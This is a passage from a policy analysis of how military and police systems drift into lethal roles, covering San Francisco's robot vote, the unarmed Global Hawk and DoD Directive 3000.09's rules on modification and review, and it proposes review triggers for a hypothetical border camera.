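On November 29, 2022, the supervisors approved the policy by 8 votes to 3. In the San Francisco Police Department's *San Francisco Police Issue Statement Regarding the Use of Remote-Controlled Robots* (2022), Chief William Scott called robots a last resort at a time when "unthinkable mass violence is becoming more commonplace". Only certain officers could have ordered robots used this way. Opponents said the policy would further militarise a force already too aggressive with poor and minority residents, according to Newser's *SF Police Can Now Use Killer Robots* (2022).

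The policy needed a second vote, on December 6. Protesters gathered at City Hall the day before, and several supervisors joined them. The board then banned lethal robots for the time being and sent the question back to a committee. The Associated Press' *San Francisco supervisors bar police robots from using deadly force for now* (2022) describes the vote as unanimous, while Wynkoop, in *Killer Police Robots Won't Be Coming to SF After All*, reports it as 8 to 3. The two accounts may refer to different votes at the same meeting.

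Supervisor Gordon Mar said he had grown "increasingly uncomfortable" with the precedent for other cities, according to Police Magazine's *San Francisco Officials Change Mind, Prohibit Use of Deadly Force* (2022). Supporters of the police were angry. Symon complained in the subheading of *SF Board of Supervisors Reverses Ruling On Police Using Robots* (2022) that the supervisors didn't care about officers' lives. Nearby Oakland had considered a similar policy that autumn and dropped it after a backlash.

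More people were paying attention on the second date, but the robots, the law and the threat were the same. The objections weren't new either. The American Friends Service Committee, a Quaker organisation, recalls in the ACLU of Northern California's *Lessons from San Francisco's Killer Robot Debate* that it had been making them for months. Because the policy needed two votes, the public had a week to object, and the supervisors could change their minds before it took effect. Without Assembly Bill 481, the question might not have come up until the police faced another gunman.

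### The Global Hawk

The Global Hawk is the closest we have to a controlled comparison for the Predator. The US Air Force used both in the war in Afghanistan. General Jumper, who had ordered the Predator armed, was the Air Force's chief of staff when it decided to leave the Global Hawk unarmed.

Before the aircraft first flew, FlightGlobal reported that the Pentagon was studying a version that would carry missiles instead of reconnaissance sensors, to shoot down ballistic missiles soon after launch. A fleet would have cost $1 billion to $2 billion.

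In April 2002, six months after the Predator's first strike, Aviation Week's *Global Hawk UAVs to remain unarmed* (2002) reported that the Air Force had drawn "a line in the sand" against arming the Global Hawk because it wanted allies and possible enemies to know that the aircraft was no threat. In Aviation Week's *Global Hawk to remain unarmed, Air Force official says*, Lieutenant Colonel Doug Boone, who oversaw the program, gave basing rights as the main reason and called the decision final for now. According to StrategyPage's *Warplanes* (2002), friendly and neutral countries let American reconnaissance aircraft fly over them because they know the aircraft are unarmed. The Global Hawk crosses oceans and often needs that permission, so arming it would have made it less useful for reconnaissance.

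A later explanation for why the Global Hawk was never armed is less convincing. Steve Enewold, an executive at the manufacturer, Northrop Grumman, told reporters that an armed Global Hawk would count as a cruise missile under arms treaties, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. He did not name the treaties. If he meant the INF Treaty, which had delayed the arming of the Predator, it covered ranges only up to 5,500 kilometres, and StrategyPage's *Global Hawk Evolves To Survive* (2022) gives the Global Hawk a range of 22,800 kilometres. The United States left that treaty in 2019 and still did not arm the aircraft, although the Air Force was by then losing interest in keeping it. A general fought to have a similar objection to arming the Predator overruled, but nobody of that rank seems to have done so for the Global Hawk.

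Refusing was also easy because the Air Force did not need a second armed drone. It was arming its Predators and planning a faster model with better weapons.

An unarmed aircraft can still contribute a great deal to an attack. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the Global Hawk flew 5 percent of the Air Force's high-altitude reconnaissance sorties but produced more than 55 percent of the images for urgent strikes, according to Defense Industry Daily's *RQ-4 Global Hawk UAVs*. The line drawn against arming the aircraft did not limit how others used its images.

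### Four explanations and what each predicts

Writers on technology and organisations offer several explanations of how a system or practice becomes something nobody planned. These explanations lead to different predictions, so we can test them against the cases.

In *The concept of function creep* (2021), the law scholar Bert-Jaap Koops defines function creep as an "imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable change" in what a data-processing system properly does. Each change looks like more of the same, and people see only later that the system now does something else. If systems change this way, the documents from the time should contain no argument about purpose. This account fits Maven's move into targeting in 2020, which nobody above the corps is known to have approved, but it fits the Heron TP very badly, since Germans argued about that drone's purpose for eight years.

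An essay published by the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, goes further than Koops and treats function creep as the normal way algorithmic systems work, because people can easily give them new functions. If that is right, a flexible system should keep gaining functions until something stops it. The Global Hawk was flexible and changed a good deal over the years without gaining a weapon. This is weak evidence against the claim, since adding a function to software costs far less than adding a missile to an aircraft.

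Diane Vaughan's idea of the normalisation of deviance comes from *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of the space shuttle that broke up in 1986. Engineers kept finding damage to the seals in the booster rockets, but the shuttle kept returning safely, and each time they came to regard a little more damage as acceptable. Her theory predicts a series of warnings and a standard that loosens after each lucky escape. Maven fits the first part, because officials knew about its high error rates while they extended it to more users, but there is no published standard that they loosened. Her theory also explains how people come to tolerate a flaw better than it explains how a system gets a new job, such as the arming of the Predator, which did not happen because people got used to a defect.

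Scott Snook's *Friendly Fire* (2000) uses the idea of practical drift to explain how two American fighters shot down two American helicopters over northern Iraq in 1994, killing 26 people. Snook found that each unit had sensibly adapted its procedures to its own work, until none behaved as the written rules led the others to expect. In a case of practical drift, change would start at the bottom, the rules would stay the same, and nobody would see the whole until the parts were used together. Germany doesn't fit this pattern at all, but Ukraine's front-line crews fit it well. So does Ukraine's separate approval of drones and guidance modules, which left nobody to review the combination.

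The simple explanation is that leaders wanted a weapon and said so. If so, we should find a dated statement of intent from someone with authority, made before the equipment changed. General Jumper's message of May 2000 and the German coalition agreement of 2021 are good examples. The Global Hawk also fits, since its leaders said they did not want it armed.

This view is weak because, in hindsight, one can nearly always find somebody important who wanted what happened. At a March 2003 hearing recorded in the House Armed Services Committee's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2004* (2003), Representative Curt Weldon said that his committee could "take direct responsibility" for the armed Predator because it had backed the idea in 1996 over the Pentagon's opposition. He had backed it, but negotiators dropped the money and nothing happened for years. Germany's defence ministry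 also asked for armed drones year after year without getting them. A leader's wish explains why an attempt was made, but other things decided whether it succeeded. The remedy is to search as hard for statements of intent that led nowhere as for those that came true.

No single explanation covers all the cases, and which one applies seems to depend on the cost of the change. A missile needs a budget, so somebody has to request it in writing, and the plain view works well. A new use for software or a robot that is already owned needs no budget and leaves little evidence of anyone's intentions, so Koops and Snook explain these changes better.

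### What let each step through

The table lists the steps that went ahead alongside those that didn't. "Low cost" covers both the price of the equipment and what the owner would lose by making the change.

| Step | Urgency | Low cost | Rapid-purchase office | Category that escaped review | Precedent | Change of supplier | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predator laser, 1999 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes: a laser is not a weapon | No | No | Went ahead |
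| Predator missile, 2000–2001 | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly: a "demonstration" | Yes: the laser | No | Went ahead after legal delays |
| Dallas robot, 2016 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes: bomb-disposal equipment | No | No | Went ahead |
| Maven used for targeting, 2020 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes: a new use, not a purchase | No | Yes | Went ahead |
| Ukrainian terminal guidance, from 2023 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly: approved as a component | Yes: armed FPV drones | No | Went ahead |
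| Heron TP missiles, December 2020 | No | No | No | No | Yes: allies' armed drones | No | Refused |
| Heron TP missiles, April 2022 | Partly | No | No | No | Yes: allies' armed drones | No | Approved with conditions |
| San Francisco robots, 2022 | No | Yes | No | No | Yes: Dallas | No | Approved, then reversed |
| Global Hawk, 2002 | Yes | No | No | No | Yes: the Predator | No | Stayed unarmed |

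Urgency looks like a weaker cause once the last four rows are included, because the Air Force was at war in Afghanistan when it decided against arming the Global Hawk. Precedent looks weaker still, because all three failed proposals had one. A change of supplier appears only once, which is too few cases to judge its effect.

Low cost is a better guide to which decisions mattered. The top five steps were all cheap for those who took them. The Heron TP's missiles cost about 15 percent of the roughly €1 billion that Germany had committed to leasing, basing and first deploying the aircraft, whereas the first cost estimate for the Predator's missile was about 1.2 percent of the price of a set of four Predators. But cheap changes can still fail, as one did in San Francisco, where the police already owned the robots.

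The steps differ most clearly in the category column. Every step that went ahead without conditions belonged, at least partly, to a category that reviewers treated as less than a weapon, and none of the other steps did. This is partly true by definition, because nobody can refuse a change that never reaches them. It is still useful to an auditor, who can ask which kinds of change the existing rules would classify as maintenance, testing or software. Reviews that did take place could end in approval or refusal, and the Predator's missile and the Heron TP's were both approved in the end.

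Nine rows are too few to prove much, and they are included because they are well documented. Several entries are matters of judgement. For example, someone might reasonably say that urgency did play a part in San Francisco, where the police chief spoke of mass violence.

### Where someone could have refused

A decision point matters more if the person there could have said no at a bearable price. These are the clearest ones.

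| Moment | Who could refuse | What refusing would have cost | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 1999: Predator laser | Air Force acquisition office | Pilots over Kosovo would have kept looking for targets by radio | Approved |
| July 2016: Dallas robot | Police chief | A longer siege, or officers in the line of fire | Approved |
| June 2018: a Heron TP able to carry missiles | Bundestag | Finding another drone, or paying more to arm one later | Lease approved, missiles postponed |
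| 2020: Maven tested for targeting | Corps commander or the Pentagon | A slower exercise | No approval above the corps on record |
| 2022: munitions on Ukrainian camera drones | Unit commanders | Troops short of shells would have lost a substitute | Allowed |
| 2024: Ukrainian guidance modules | Defence ministry | Little, if it had bought guidance and withheld only automatic targeting | Bought, with no published limit on later stages |
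| December 2020: Heron TP missiles | SPD | Sixteen months, and a spokesman's resignation | Refused |
| December 2022: San Francisco robots | Supervisors | An option for a very rare emergency | Reversed |

Refusing an upgrade is risky in the middle of a war or a siege, so it would be unfair to blame a Ukrainian commander in 2022 for not stopping to discuss the future of autonomous weapons. In Maven's 2020 test, however, the corps could have waited a month for an answer and lost almost nothing.

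Germany's refusal in December 2020 was easier to make than it looks. The manufacturer was not due to deliver the aircraft until 2021, and even after the approval the government expected to wait two more years for an armed one. If the Heron TP had already been flying over German troops, the pilots' complaint about being condemned to watch would have been much harder to answer.

In 1980 the British scholar David Collingridge described the drawback of refusing early. Nobody knows what harm a technology will do while it is new and easy to change, and by the time they know, it has become hard to change. The German parliament found one way around this when it leased an aircraft that could carry missiles and put off deciding whether to arm it until it knew more. But once a country has paid for such an aircraft, leaving the missiles off starts to look wasteful.

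### Learning by steps

The strongest objection to all this is that armed forces learn by moving in small steps, and that doing so can save lives. In 1999 the US Air Force had no recent experience with armed drones to base a sensible policy on. Crews tried a laser over Kosovo, found that it worked and learned what to ask for next. If they had been required to settle the system's final use first, the result would have been either a refusal based on guesswork or a plan that the first month of fighting proved wrong.

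The new capability may also be safer for civilians than what it replaces. As part of its case, the German ministry argued that a drone that has circled for hours and carries a small missile, which the crew can divert in flight, should kill fewer civilians than a jet called in at the last minute. Dahlmann accepts that long observation can help crews choose targets, but notes that drone strikes have continued to kill civilians, which weakens the argument considerably. The argument about protecting soldiers is sounder, and she calls it very strong.

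Most of this is right, and it is a good reason not to require permission for every small change. But a review can end in approval. The Bundestag's budget committee reviewed the Heron TP's missiles and approved them, and the treaty lawyers who held up the Predator eventually let its tests go ahead. In both cases, somebody with authority had considered the upgrade as a change of role, and the people who flew the aircraft knew what they were allowed to do.

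Learning also depends on written records. After the war over Kosovo, Air Combat Command put the Predators' lasers in storage, and the Air Force nearly lost the result of a successful experiment. A short review in the summer of 1999, on whether Predators should guide weapons, would have given Jumper an answer months before he found the lasers gone. It would also have given opponents of armed drones a chance to speak while the aircraft carried a laser but no weapons.

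The complaint that debate causes delay is fair, and Germany is the best evidence for it. The SPD asked for more debate after the ministry had already held one for months, and a party that doesn't want to decide can always ask for more. San Francisco's supervisors, by contrast, had a fixed date for their second vote and decided within a week.

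## Deciding which upgrades need a new review

An armed force could end up with a weapon that nobody had decided to build if no change needed permission, but it would learn very little from using its equipment if every small change did. Whoever writes the rule has to use the baseline and a list of triggers to decide which changes need permission.

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 is the most detailed public rule of this kind, and much of its wording is worth borrowing. But nearly all of it applies only once a system is already a weapon, which makes it weak for checking whether upgrades are turning a support system into one.

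### What the directive leaves out

The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 (2023) does not cover unarmed platforms, cyber tools, mines, unguided munitions, or munitions that an operator guides by hand, for example with a laser or along a wire. It also leaves out any autonomous system that is not a weapon system.

Under these exclusions, the laser that Big Safari fitted to the Predator in 1999 would not have needed a review, because the aircraft was unarmed. Maven's move into targeting in 2020 probably would not have needed one either, because Maven was on-screen software and fired nothing. Both changes moved a system along the role scale, but the directive would not have applied to either system until much later.

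The directive also binds only the Pentagon. Human Rights Watch (2023) pointed out that it does not apply to the CIA, and that the United States has no government-wide policy on autonomous weapons in law enforcement or border control.

### Two approvals for an autonomous weapon

An autonomous weapon needs the senior review unless it is exempt. The Pentagon's policy chief and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve it before formal development and again before fielding. The research chief must also approve it before formal development, and the acquisition chief must also approve it before fielding.

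Among other things, they check that the weapon will finish an attack within the time and area its commander intended, and that if it can't, it will stop or ask for instructions. They also check the test plans, the risk to people and things that are not targets, and the legal review. The design must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

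People often misread that last phrase. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), it requires a human to assess the situation and decide to deploy the weapon, which can then operate autonomously. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a defence official nevertheless said that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop". CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* had already noted that the policy never uses the term "human in the loop". Taking the human out of the loop therefore does not breach the directive, but it does move the weapon into a category that may need more review.

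When the review happens depends on the definitions of formal development and fielding. Formal development begins after early research and a preliminary design review, so a laboratory can do a lot of work on a system before it needs a review. Fielding means any operational use, even of a prototype. Officials were still calling the armed Predator a demonstration three weeks after it had fired in combat, but under the 2023 text that use would have counted as fielding regardless of the label.

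### When a changed weapon needs a new review

The directive has two rules about modification. The first requires the senior review for an autonomous weapon made by modifying a non-autonomous one. Kahn (2023), in *Decoding the Defense Department's Updated Directive on Autonomous Weapons*, explains that the 2023 update made this requirement explicit, and that it applies even when the original weapon has been in service for years.

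The second rule concerns autonomous weapons that have already passed the review. A modified version needs a new review if any of these "substantially differ": its algorithms, its intended missions, environments, or targets, or the countermeasures the enemy is likely to use. The difference must also be large enough to take the weapon outside what the officials approved.

Because of that second condition, a broad first approval can leave the rule with little effect on later upgrades. Suppose the officials approve a drone for attacking enemy vehicles in any terrain. Moving it from the desert to a city is a big change, but the approval still covers it. If they had approved it only for attacking tanks in open desert, the same move would need a new review.

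The directive gives no measure of "substantially", and the organisation that owns the weapon makes the initial decision on whether to submit it. A working group with members from seven parts of the Pentagon can advise on that decision, but only if the owner asks. Separately, combatant commanders, who run operations, must make sure that nobody uses or modifies a weapon in a way that takes it outside the exemptions without approval. This duty covers new uses of unchanged equipment, but it relies on the commander who wants the new use to report it.

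The five differences are the best part of the directive, but they apply only to weapons that can already select and engage targets by themselves. The rule does not cover a labelling program, even if its targets, missions and algorithms all change.

### The exemptions and the waiver

Four kinds of weapon are exempt from the senior review. The first is semi-autonomous weapons with no mode intended for autonomous operation. The second is supervised autonomous weapons that defend a staffed installation or a crewed vehicle against sudden or mass attacks and fire only at materiel, meaning equipment and not people. A similar exemption covers weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels. The fourth kind is weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel.

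The exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles was new in 2023. The drone analyst Zachary Kallenborn told Breaking Defense that the exemption made an armed version of the robot dog Spot easier to develop, because a robot may now carry a weapon to protect itself from other equipment. An engineer could sensibly fit such a weapon for self-defence, but a later commander would then have an armed robot that can do more than defend itself.

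The deputy secretary of defence can also waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need" if one of the reviewing officials asks. The weapon must still be tested and reviewed by lawyers, because other parts of the directive require it. But the directive sets no end date for a waiver and doesn't require anyone to carry out the missed review afterwards. Human Rights Watch urged the Pentagon to limit its use of waivers and to be open about its reviews.

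### A border camera with six upgrades

Suppose the US Army puts a camera on a tower to watch the border near a small post where its soldiers live. Each year someone improves the camera.

| Upgrade | Role step | Position under the 2023 directive | What the directive requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tower sends video to the post | 1 | Excluded as an unarmed platform | Nothing |
| Software labels people, vehicles and drones | 2 | Excluded as not a weapon system | Nothing |
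| The software ranks them and suggests which to stop | 3 | Excluded as not a weapon system | Nothing |
| The software aims a separate gun, which a soldier fires | 4 | Disputed | Nothing, or the same as at step 5 |
| The Army mounts a gun on the tower, and a soldier picks the target and fires | 5 | Semi-autonomous weapon, exempt from senior review | A written reason for the exemption, legal review, testing, trained operators |
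| The gun picks targets and fires by itself | 6 | Autonomous weapon | Senior review twice, unless a defensive exemption applies |

If a border agency owned the tower, the directive would not apply to any of these rows.

The dispute at step 4 is about where a weapon system ends. The Pentagon's dictionary defines a weapon system as a weapon and all the related equipment it needs to be self-sufficient. On a narrow reading, the gun is the weapon system, and the tower is an unarmed platform that passes it information, as a soldier with binoculars and a radio would. On a broad reading, the tower and gun form one system. The directive somewhat supports the broad reading, because its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes weapon systems that use autonomy for "cuing potential targets to operators".

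A practical way to decide whether the tower is an aid or part of the weapon is to unplug it. The tower is an aid if the soldier can still aim through the gun's own sight, and part of the weapon if the gun becomes useless. If it is part of the weapon, its software should get the same testing and legal review as a weapon. Neither classification leads to the senior review, because a soldier still selects the target, and CSIS's wider definition of an autonomous weapon would not change this outcome. Just Security adds that it is unclear where the directive would place AI agents that plan and carry out several steps of an operation.

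At step 5, the Army has to write down its reasoning for the first time. Before formal development and again before fielding, it should document that the gun is semi-autonomous and has no mode in which it is intended to act alone. Its lawyers must review the modification. The gun must go through realistic tests, and the Army must certify that the operators know what it can do.

This scrutiny is substantial, but it only covers whether the gun works and is lawful. No one outside the Army has to agree that the border should have guns on towers. The word "intended" is also a potential loophole. If the supplier's software includes an automatic mode that the Army has disabled, the Army can say it does not intend to use that mode. The document should list every disabled mode and who can enable it.

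At step 6 an update removes the soldier's approval, and the senior officials see the tower for the first time. By then the Army has the tower, the gun, the trained crews and perhaps several years of good results, and it presents the officials with a change to one setting.

Even this review may not happen. The exemption for defending installations applies if a soldier supervises the gun and can stop it, and if the gun fires only at drones attacking the post. It also covers networked defence, so the tower may stand some distance from the post. A gun that selects people as targets is not exempt. A truck is harder to classify because it is materiel with a driver inside, and the directive has no separate rule for occupied vehicles. The Army could probably argue that a truck counts as materiel, since systems such as Patriot defend against crewed aircraft.

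The exemption makes sense for its original purpose. Someone defending a base against thirty drones has no time to approve each shot, and a mistaken shot will usually destroy a machine rather than kill a person. The risk comes if a later update adds vehicles to a target list that began with drones. The Army must document the exemption before development and before fielding, but the directive does not require it to do so again after each update.

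*Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo from Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that aims to reform and speed up the Pentagon's approvals for buying and fielding counter-drone weapons.

### A review that hardly anyone has needed

In March 2019, more than six years after the first version of the directive, a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had been required to go through the senior review. Michael Horowitz, the official in charge of updating the directive, confirmed in 2022 that this was still true, according to FedScoop's *Pentagon's autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp*.

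After the 2023 update, the Pentagon stopped answering questions about its reviews of autonomous weapons. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that officials repeatedly declined to discuss any particular weapon, though one senior expert on autonomy said that August, "We have started that process", and added that it was "not unclassified". This remark is the only public sign that a weapon may have entered the review, and it doesn't identify the weapon or show whether anyone approved it.

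A decade without a review could mean that the Pentagon was cautious and built nothing that needed one. Kahn offers some support for this, reporting that some Pentagon leaders saw the directive as a barrier to autonomous weapons, although it bans none. The lack of reviews could also mean that project managers designed their weapons to fit the exemptions, or that owners were lenient in classifying their own systems. Knowing how many weapons their owners declared exempt, and why, would help show which explanation is right. The directive calls for documents recording this, but the Pentagon does not publish them.

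This record gives auditors a reason not to assume that a strict review catches anything just because it exists. A better measure is how many changes were considered for review.

### What lawyers check

Legal review applies further down the role scale. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977) requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a "new weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. The United States never joined the protocol but reviews its weapons under its own policy, and Directive 3000.09 extends these reviews to the "modification" of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons.

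Article 36 does not mention modifications. The Red Cross's 2006 guide to these reviews counts a weapon as "new" if it is an existing weapon modified in a way that alters its function, or if it changed after passing a review. This reading is sensible because otherwise a state could get a simple weapon approved and add the controversial features later without another review.

The phrase "means or method of warfare" could also cover software that doesn't fire a weapon. An army that starts choosing targets from a ranked list has arguably adopted a new method, even if the list comes from a program it bought to sort pictures. By that argument, the border tower would get a legal review at step 3 or 4. States disagree on what the phrase covers, and no international body checks whether they carry out the reviews.

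Whether the tower's gun is lawful depends partly on how well its software can distinguish a rifle from a shovel. Lawyers rely on engineers for this information, so a favourable legal opinion is based on a test of one version of the software at one place. The lawyers should list the facts they relied on. If an upgrade changes any of those facts, the opinion no longer covers the system, no matter who made the change or how small it looked.

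However, a legal review can only establish whether a use of the tower would be lawful. In Germany, lawyers found that armed drones were generally lawful, but the Bundestag still had to decide whether it wanted them.

### Testing again after a change

The directive is most precise about retesting. After the first full operational test, any further change must go through suitable checks to make sure it has not weakened critical safety features. Testers must also look for new "operating states".

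An operating state is what the machine is doing at a given moment. The tower's gun might have four: watching, tracking, waiting for approval and firing. A table called the state transition matrix lists which states can follow each state. In the approved version, the gun can go from tracking to waiting and from waiting to firing. Suppose an update also lets it go straight from tracking to firing if the radio link fails. The update adds an entry to the matrix but no new state, and the gun can now fire without approval. A tester who checked the four states one by one would miss the change, because each state still works as before. Under the directive, a change to the matrix may require a new operational test of the whole system.

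Anyone can use this technique, including on systems that are not weapons. The supplier provides the matrix with each release, and the owner compares it with the one in the baseline. The technique works less well for a language model, which does not have a short list of states.

The directive also requires monitoring for changes in the system's design or surroundings that call for more testing. For weapons that go through the senior review, it must also cover data inputs and use. Maven, which has many data feeds, would have benefited from this rule.

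Testers must also confirm that engineers can reprogram the software quickly. This is a safety measure, because a fault such as the gun tracking ambulances needs to be fixed the day it is discovered, but it also makes every other change quicker.

### How civilian rules handle changes

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires a new assessment when someone makes a "substantial modification" to a high-risk AI system. A modification is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the first assessment and it either affects the system's compliance with the Act or changes its intended purpose. A company or agency that gives an ordinary AI system a high-risk purpose takes on the provider's duties, even if it does not change the code.

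The Act's high-risk list includes software that detects or recognises people for border control. In Europe, a border agency's tower would therefore need a serious assessment at about step 2, four steps earlier than under the Pentagon's directive. But the Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. If the agency handed the tower to the army, which then put a gun on it, the Act would no longer cover the tower, even though it would be more dangerous.

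The duties for high-risk systems were originally due to apply from August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, until December 2, 2027 at the latest for systems like the tower. Anyone relying on these rules should check which date now applies.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) handles AI in medical devices differently. A manufacturer can submit a plan for future changes along with its application for the device. The plan describes each change, explains how the company will make and test it, and assesses the risks. Once the FDA has approved the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application, as long as the device keeps its intended use. For example, a company whose software detects strokes on brain scans might get advance permission to retrain it for a new scanner, provided its accuracy stays above a set level. The company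 would have to apply again if it wanted the software to recommend treatment.

For an armed force, one advantage of this over the European approach is that it makes most updates faster. The owner of the border tower could approve in advance a sharper camera, retraining on winter images and a longer list of drone types, each with a test to pass. The reviewers could then spend their time on unplanned changes.

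The comparison with the FDA has limits. The FDA is independent of the companies and can keep a device off the market, whereas the Pentagon reviews weapons that it also buys and uses. Enemies also adapt on purpose, so a military plan will miss changes that later become urgent. That is a reason to revise the plan often, but not to treat a new purpose as a routine update.

### A rewrite in progress

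The White House memorandum's deadline for updating Directive 3000.09 passed on September 3, 2026. No new text seems to have become public by early December, so it is unknown whether the modification rules have changed. The 2023 text remains the best public guide.

The memorandum orders the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to bring in the most advanced models rapidly, but it also orders standard methods for testing AI. It includes a form of change control, requiring that no company be able to "materially modify" an AI system that the forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. That would stop a supplier from quietly changing the tower's software, but it does not limit changes that the government itself wants.

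Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth on June 12 about any revision of the autonomous weapons policy that speeds up fielding, compresses testing or limits human judgement. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* quotes his warning that the United States could lose "access, basing, or overflight rights" because of accidents. A similar concern had kept the Global Hawk unarmed. Gallego asked for answers by June 26, and had not heard back when NOTUS spoke to him the week after he sent the letter. Horowitz, who had left the Pentagon, was less worried. He told NOTUS that he had drafted the 2023 version of the policy to adapt to new technology, and that he trusted the military to want weapons that work.

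The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy may matter more than the rewrite. It aims to put new models into use within 30 days of their public release. It also introduced the "any lawful use" clause, under which a supplier may not forbid a use that the law allows, and set up a board that can waive requirements that do not come from statute. Directive 3000.09 is department policy, not statute, so on a plain reading the board could waive parts of it, including the modification rules, although the directive reserves its own waiver for the deputy secretary. No published decision shows the board doing so.

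The Senate's draft of the 2027 defence act would make that harder by writing some of the directive's testing rules for fully autonomous weapons into law. It would also require the Pentagon to report incidents to Congress, and would forbid using AI to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment", which it does not define. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, the draft otherwise largely supports wider use of AI, and its passage was uncertain. The House version is less detailed and mostly tells the Pentagon to consider the same issues when it updates the directive. Congress was still working on the act in early December.

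Draft language from the U.S. Senate (2026), published by Senator Chris Coons, would sort the Pentagon's AI by risk. The lowest level is for software whose failure would do little harm. The next is for software that uses private data such as medical records, or whose failure would severely affect its mission. These levels help decide how much testing a system needs, but they are less useful against drift because software can take on a different job without failing.

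According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), the defence act for 2024 requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of changes to the directive.

Hegseth also wants a new headquarters that would speed up changes further. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports his promise to "fuse procurement with operations at scale" and let fighters and engineers "rapidly iterate". Decisions and money would move closer to front-line units. The target date for the headquarters is October 1, 2027. The Pentagon wants legislation for it, but if Congress does not act, Hegseth "can delegate available authorities as necessary", according to a November 30 memo quoted in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026).

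There are good reasons for the plan. Ukraine's crews improved their drones quickly because the people who built them talked to the people who flew them. But Big Safari also worked quickly and without most reviews, and the Predator went from observing to guiding bombs in seven weeks. The 2023 directive makes the military services, the special operations command and the defence agencies responsible for submitting weapons for senior review. That list would not include a new command that buys and modifies its own weapons, so the rewrite of the directive should add it.

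### Software that never stops changing

Elke Schwarz, a political theorist at Queen Mary University of London, objects that rules of this kind fail when systems change constantly, because reviews are designed for finished products and the makers of military AI intend to keep changing theirs.

Simple arithmetic supports her argument. If a supplier releases a new version every month and a review takes three months, the reviewers will approve a version that the unit stopped using two or three releases ago. Under a 30-day target, a thorough review of each new model would take up the whole period. Software development is also speeding up. *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) reports on guidance for "Accelerated Mission Software" that took effect on September 8. Senator Mike Rounds told NOTUS that a policy on this technology may be out of date after six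 months.

Schwarz is right about any rule that compares each release with the one before. Every step will look small, so reviewers will never have a reason to object. Comparing each release with the baseline solves that part of the problem because it shows the accumulated change.

Her objection is also weaker against a rule based on what the system is used for. The tower's software could go through fifty versions without anyone connecting it to a gun. Connecting them requires a cable or an interface, and someone has to order it. Such connections are rare enough to review, however fast the code changes.

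Her objection is harder to answer for general-purpose language models, because a new job may not require a new release or a new connection. The same is true of the tools that Maven's users build for themselves.

### Writing the baseline and the triggers

A baseline should be short enough for a busy officer to read and specific enough that a later upgrade could make it false. For the border tower, it might read: "The tower films the border between [point A] and [point B] for the soldiers at the post. Its software may label people, vehicles and drones, and the labels go only to the screen at the post. If the link fails, the camera keeps recording and does nothing else. The mast can carry another 40 kilograms, and the software has an unused output for coordinates. The brigade commander approved this on [date]. Only the secretary of the Army may approve a link to a weapon."

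The spare capacity and the unused output are included because of the Predator's attachment points, and the lost link is included because of Ukraine's drones. The last sentence copies the German arrangement for the Heron TP.

The directive's five differences are a good starting list of triggers for a new review if the owner applies them from step 1. The cases suggest adding changes in connections and control to that list. It also helps to separate changes that need only a new test from those that need a new decision about the system's role. Replacing one model with another that does the same job needs only a new test, and automated tests might well fit into 30 days.

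| What changes | Test again | Decide again |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms | A new model labels the same things | The software starts to rank or recommend |
| Mission | The tower watches at night as well | The army uses the pictures to choose targets |
| Environment | Snow covers the same stretch of border | The army moves the tower to a town or a war zone |
| Targets | The software learns a new type of drone | Someone adds people to a list of drones |
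| Countermeasures | Smoke or camouflage hides vehicles | Jamming leads someone to propose acting without the operator |
| Connections | The post gets a second screen | Anyone links the tower to a weapon, or to a unit that controls one |
| Control | The approval button moves | Approval becomes optional, or the machine may act when the link fails |

Someone outside the project should decide which column a change belongs in, because the project's staff will nearly always prefer the first. Once a year, that person should also compare the current system with the baseline, even if no single change has triggered a new review.

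Emergency upgrades need a waiver from review that has an end date. The White House memorandum offers a model in an unrelated passage about suppliers that break its policies. An agency that wants to keep using such a supplier can get an exception for at most a year, and the agency's head must report the exception in writing within 30 days. A wartime link between the tower and a gun could get a similar exception with a shorter limit, and engineers would disconnect the link if nobody had reviewed it by then.

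Before adopting a list of triggers, the owner can test it on old cases. The list above would have required a decision on the Predator's laser in April 1999, Maven's targeting trial in 2020 and the first Ukrainian camera drone that carried a grenade. The owner should also test the list on a few years of routine updates to its own systems. If most of those updates fall in the right-hand column, the list is too long, and people will soon find ways around it.

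## Testing whether human approval still decides

The triggers for the border tower include any update that makes a soldier's approval optional. But approval can also lose its effect without any change to the software, the button or the rule. Suppose the tower's software suggests which vehicles to stop, and the soldier approves every suggestion without looking at the video. The tower is still officially at step 3, recommend, but the soldier no longer decides which vehicles to stop. When the suggestions are targets for attack, Blanchard and Bruun call such a system a de facto autonomous weapon.

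Testing whether human approval still decides requires measuring what the approvers do. Reading the procedure isn't enough, because nearly every such procedure requires a human decision. The best-known dispute over this kind of approval concerns Israel's war in Gaza.

### The Gospel and Lavender

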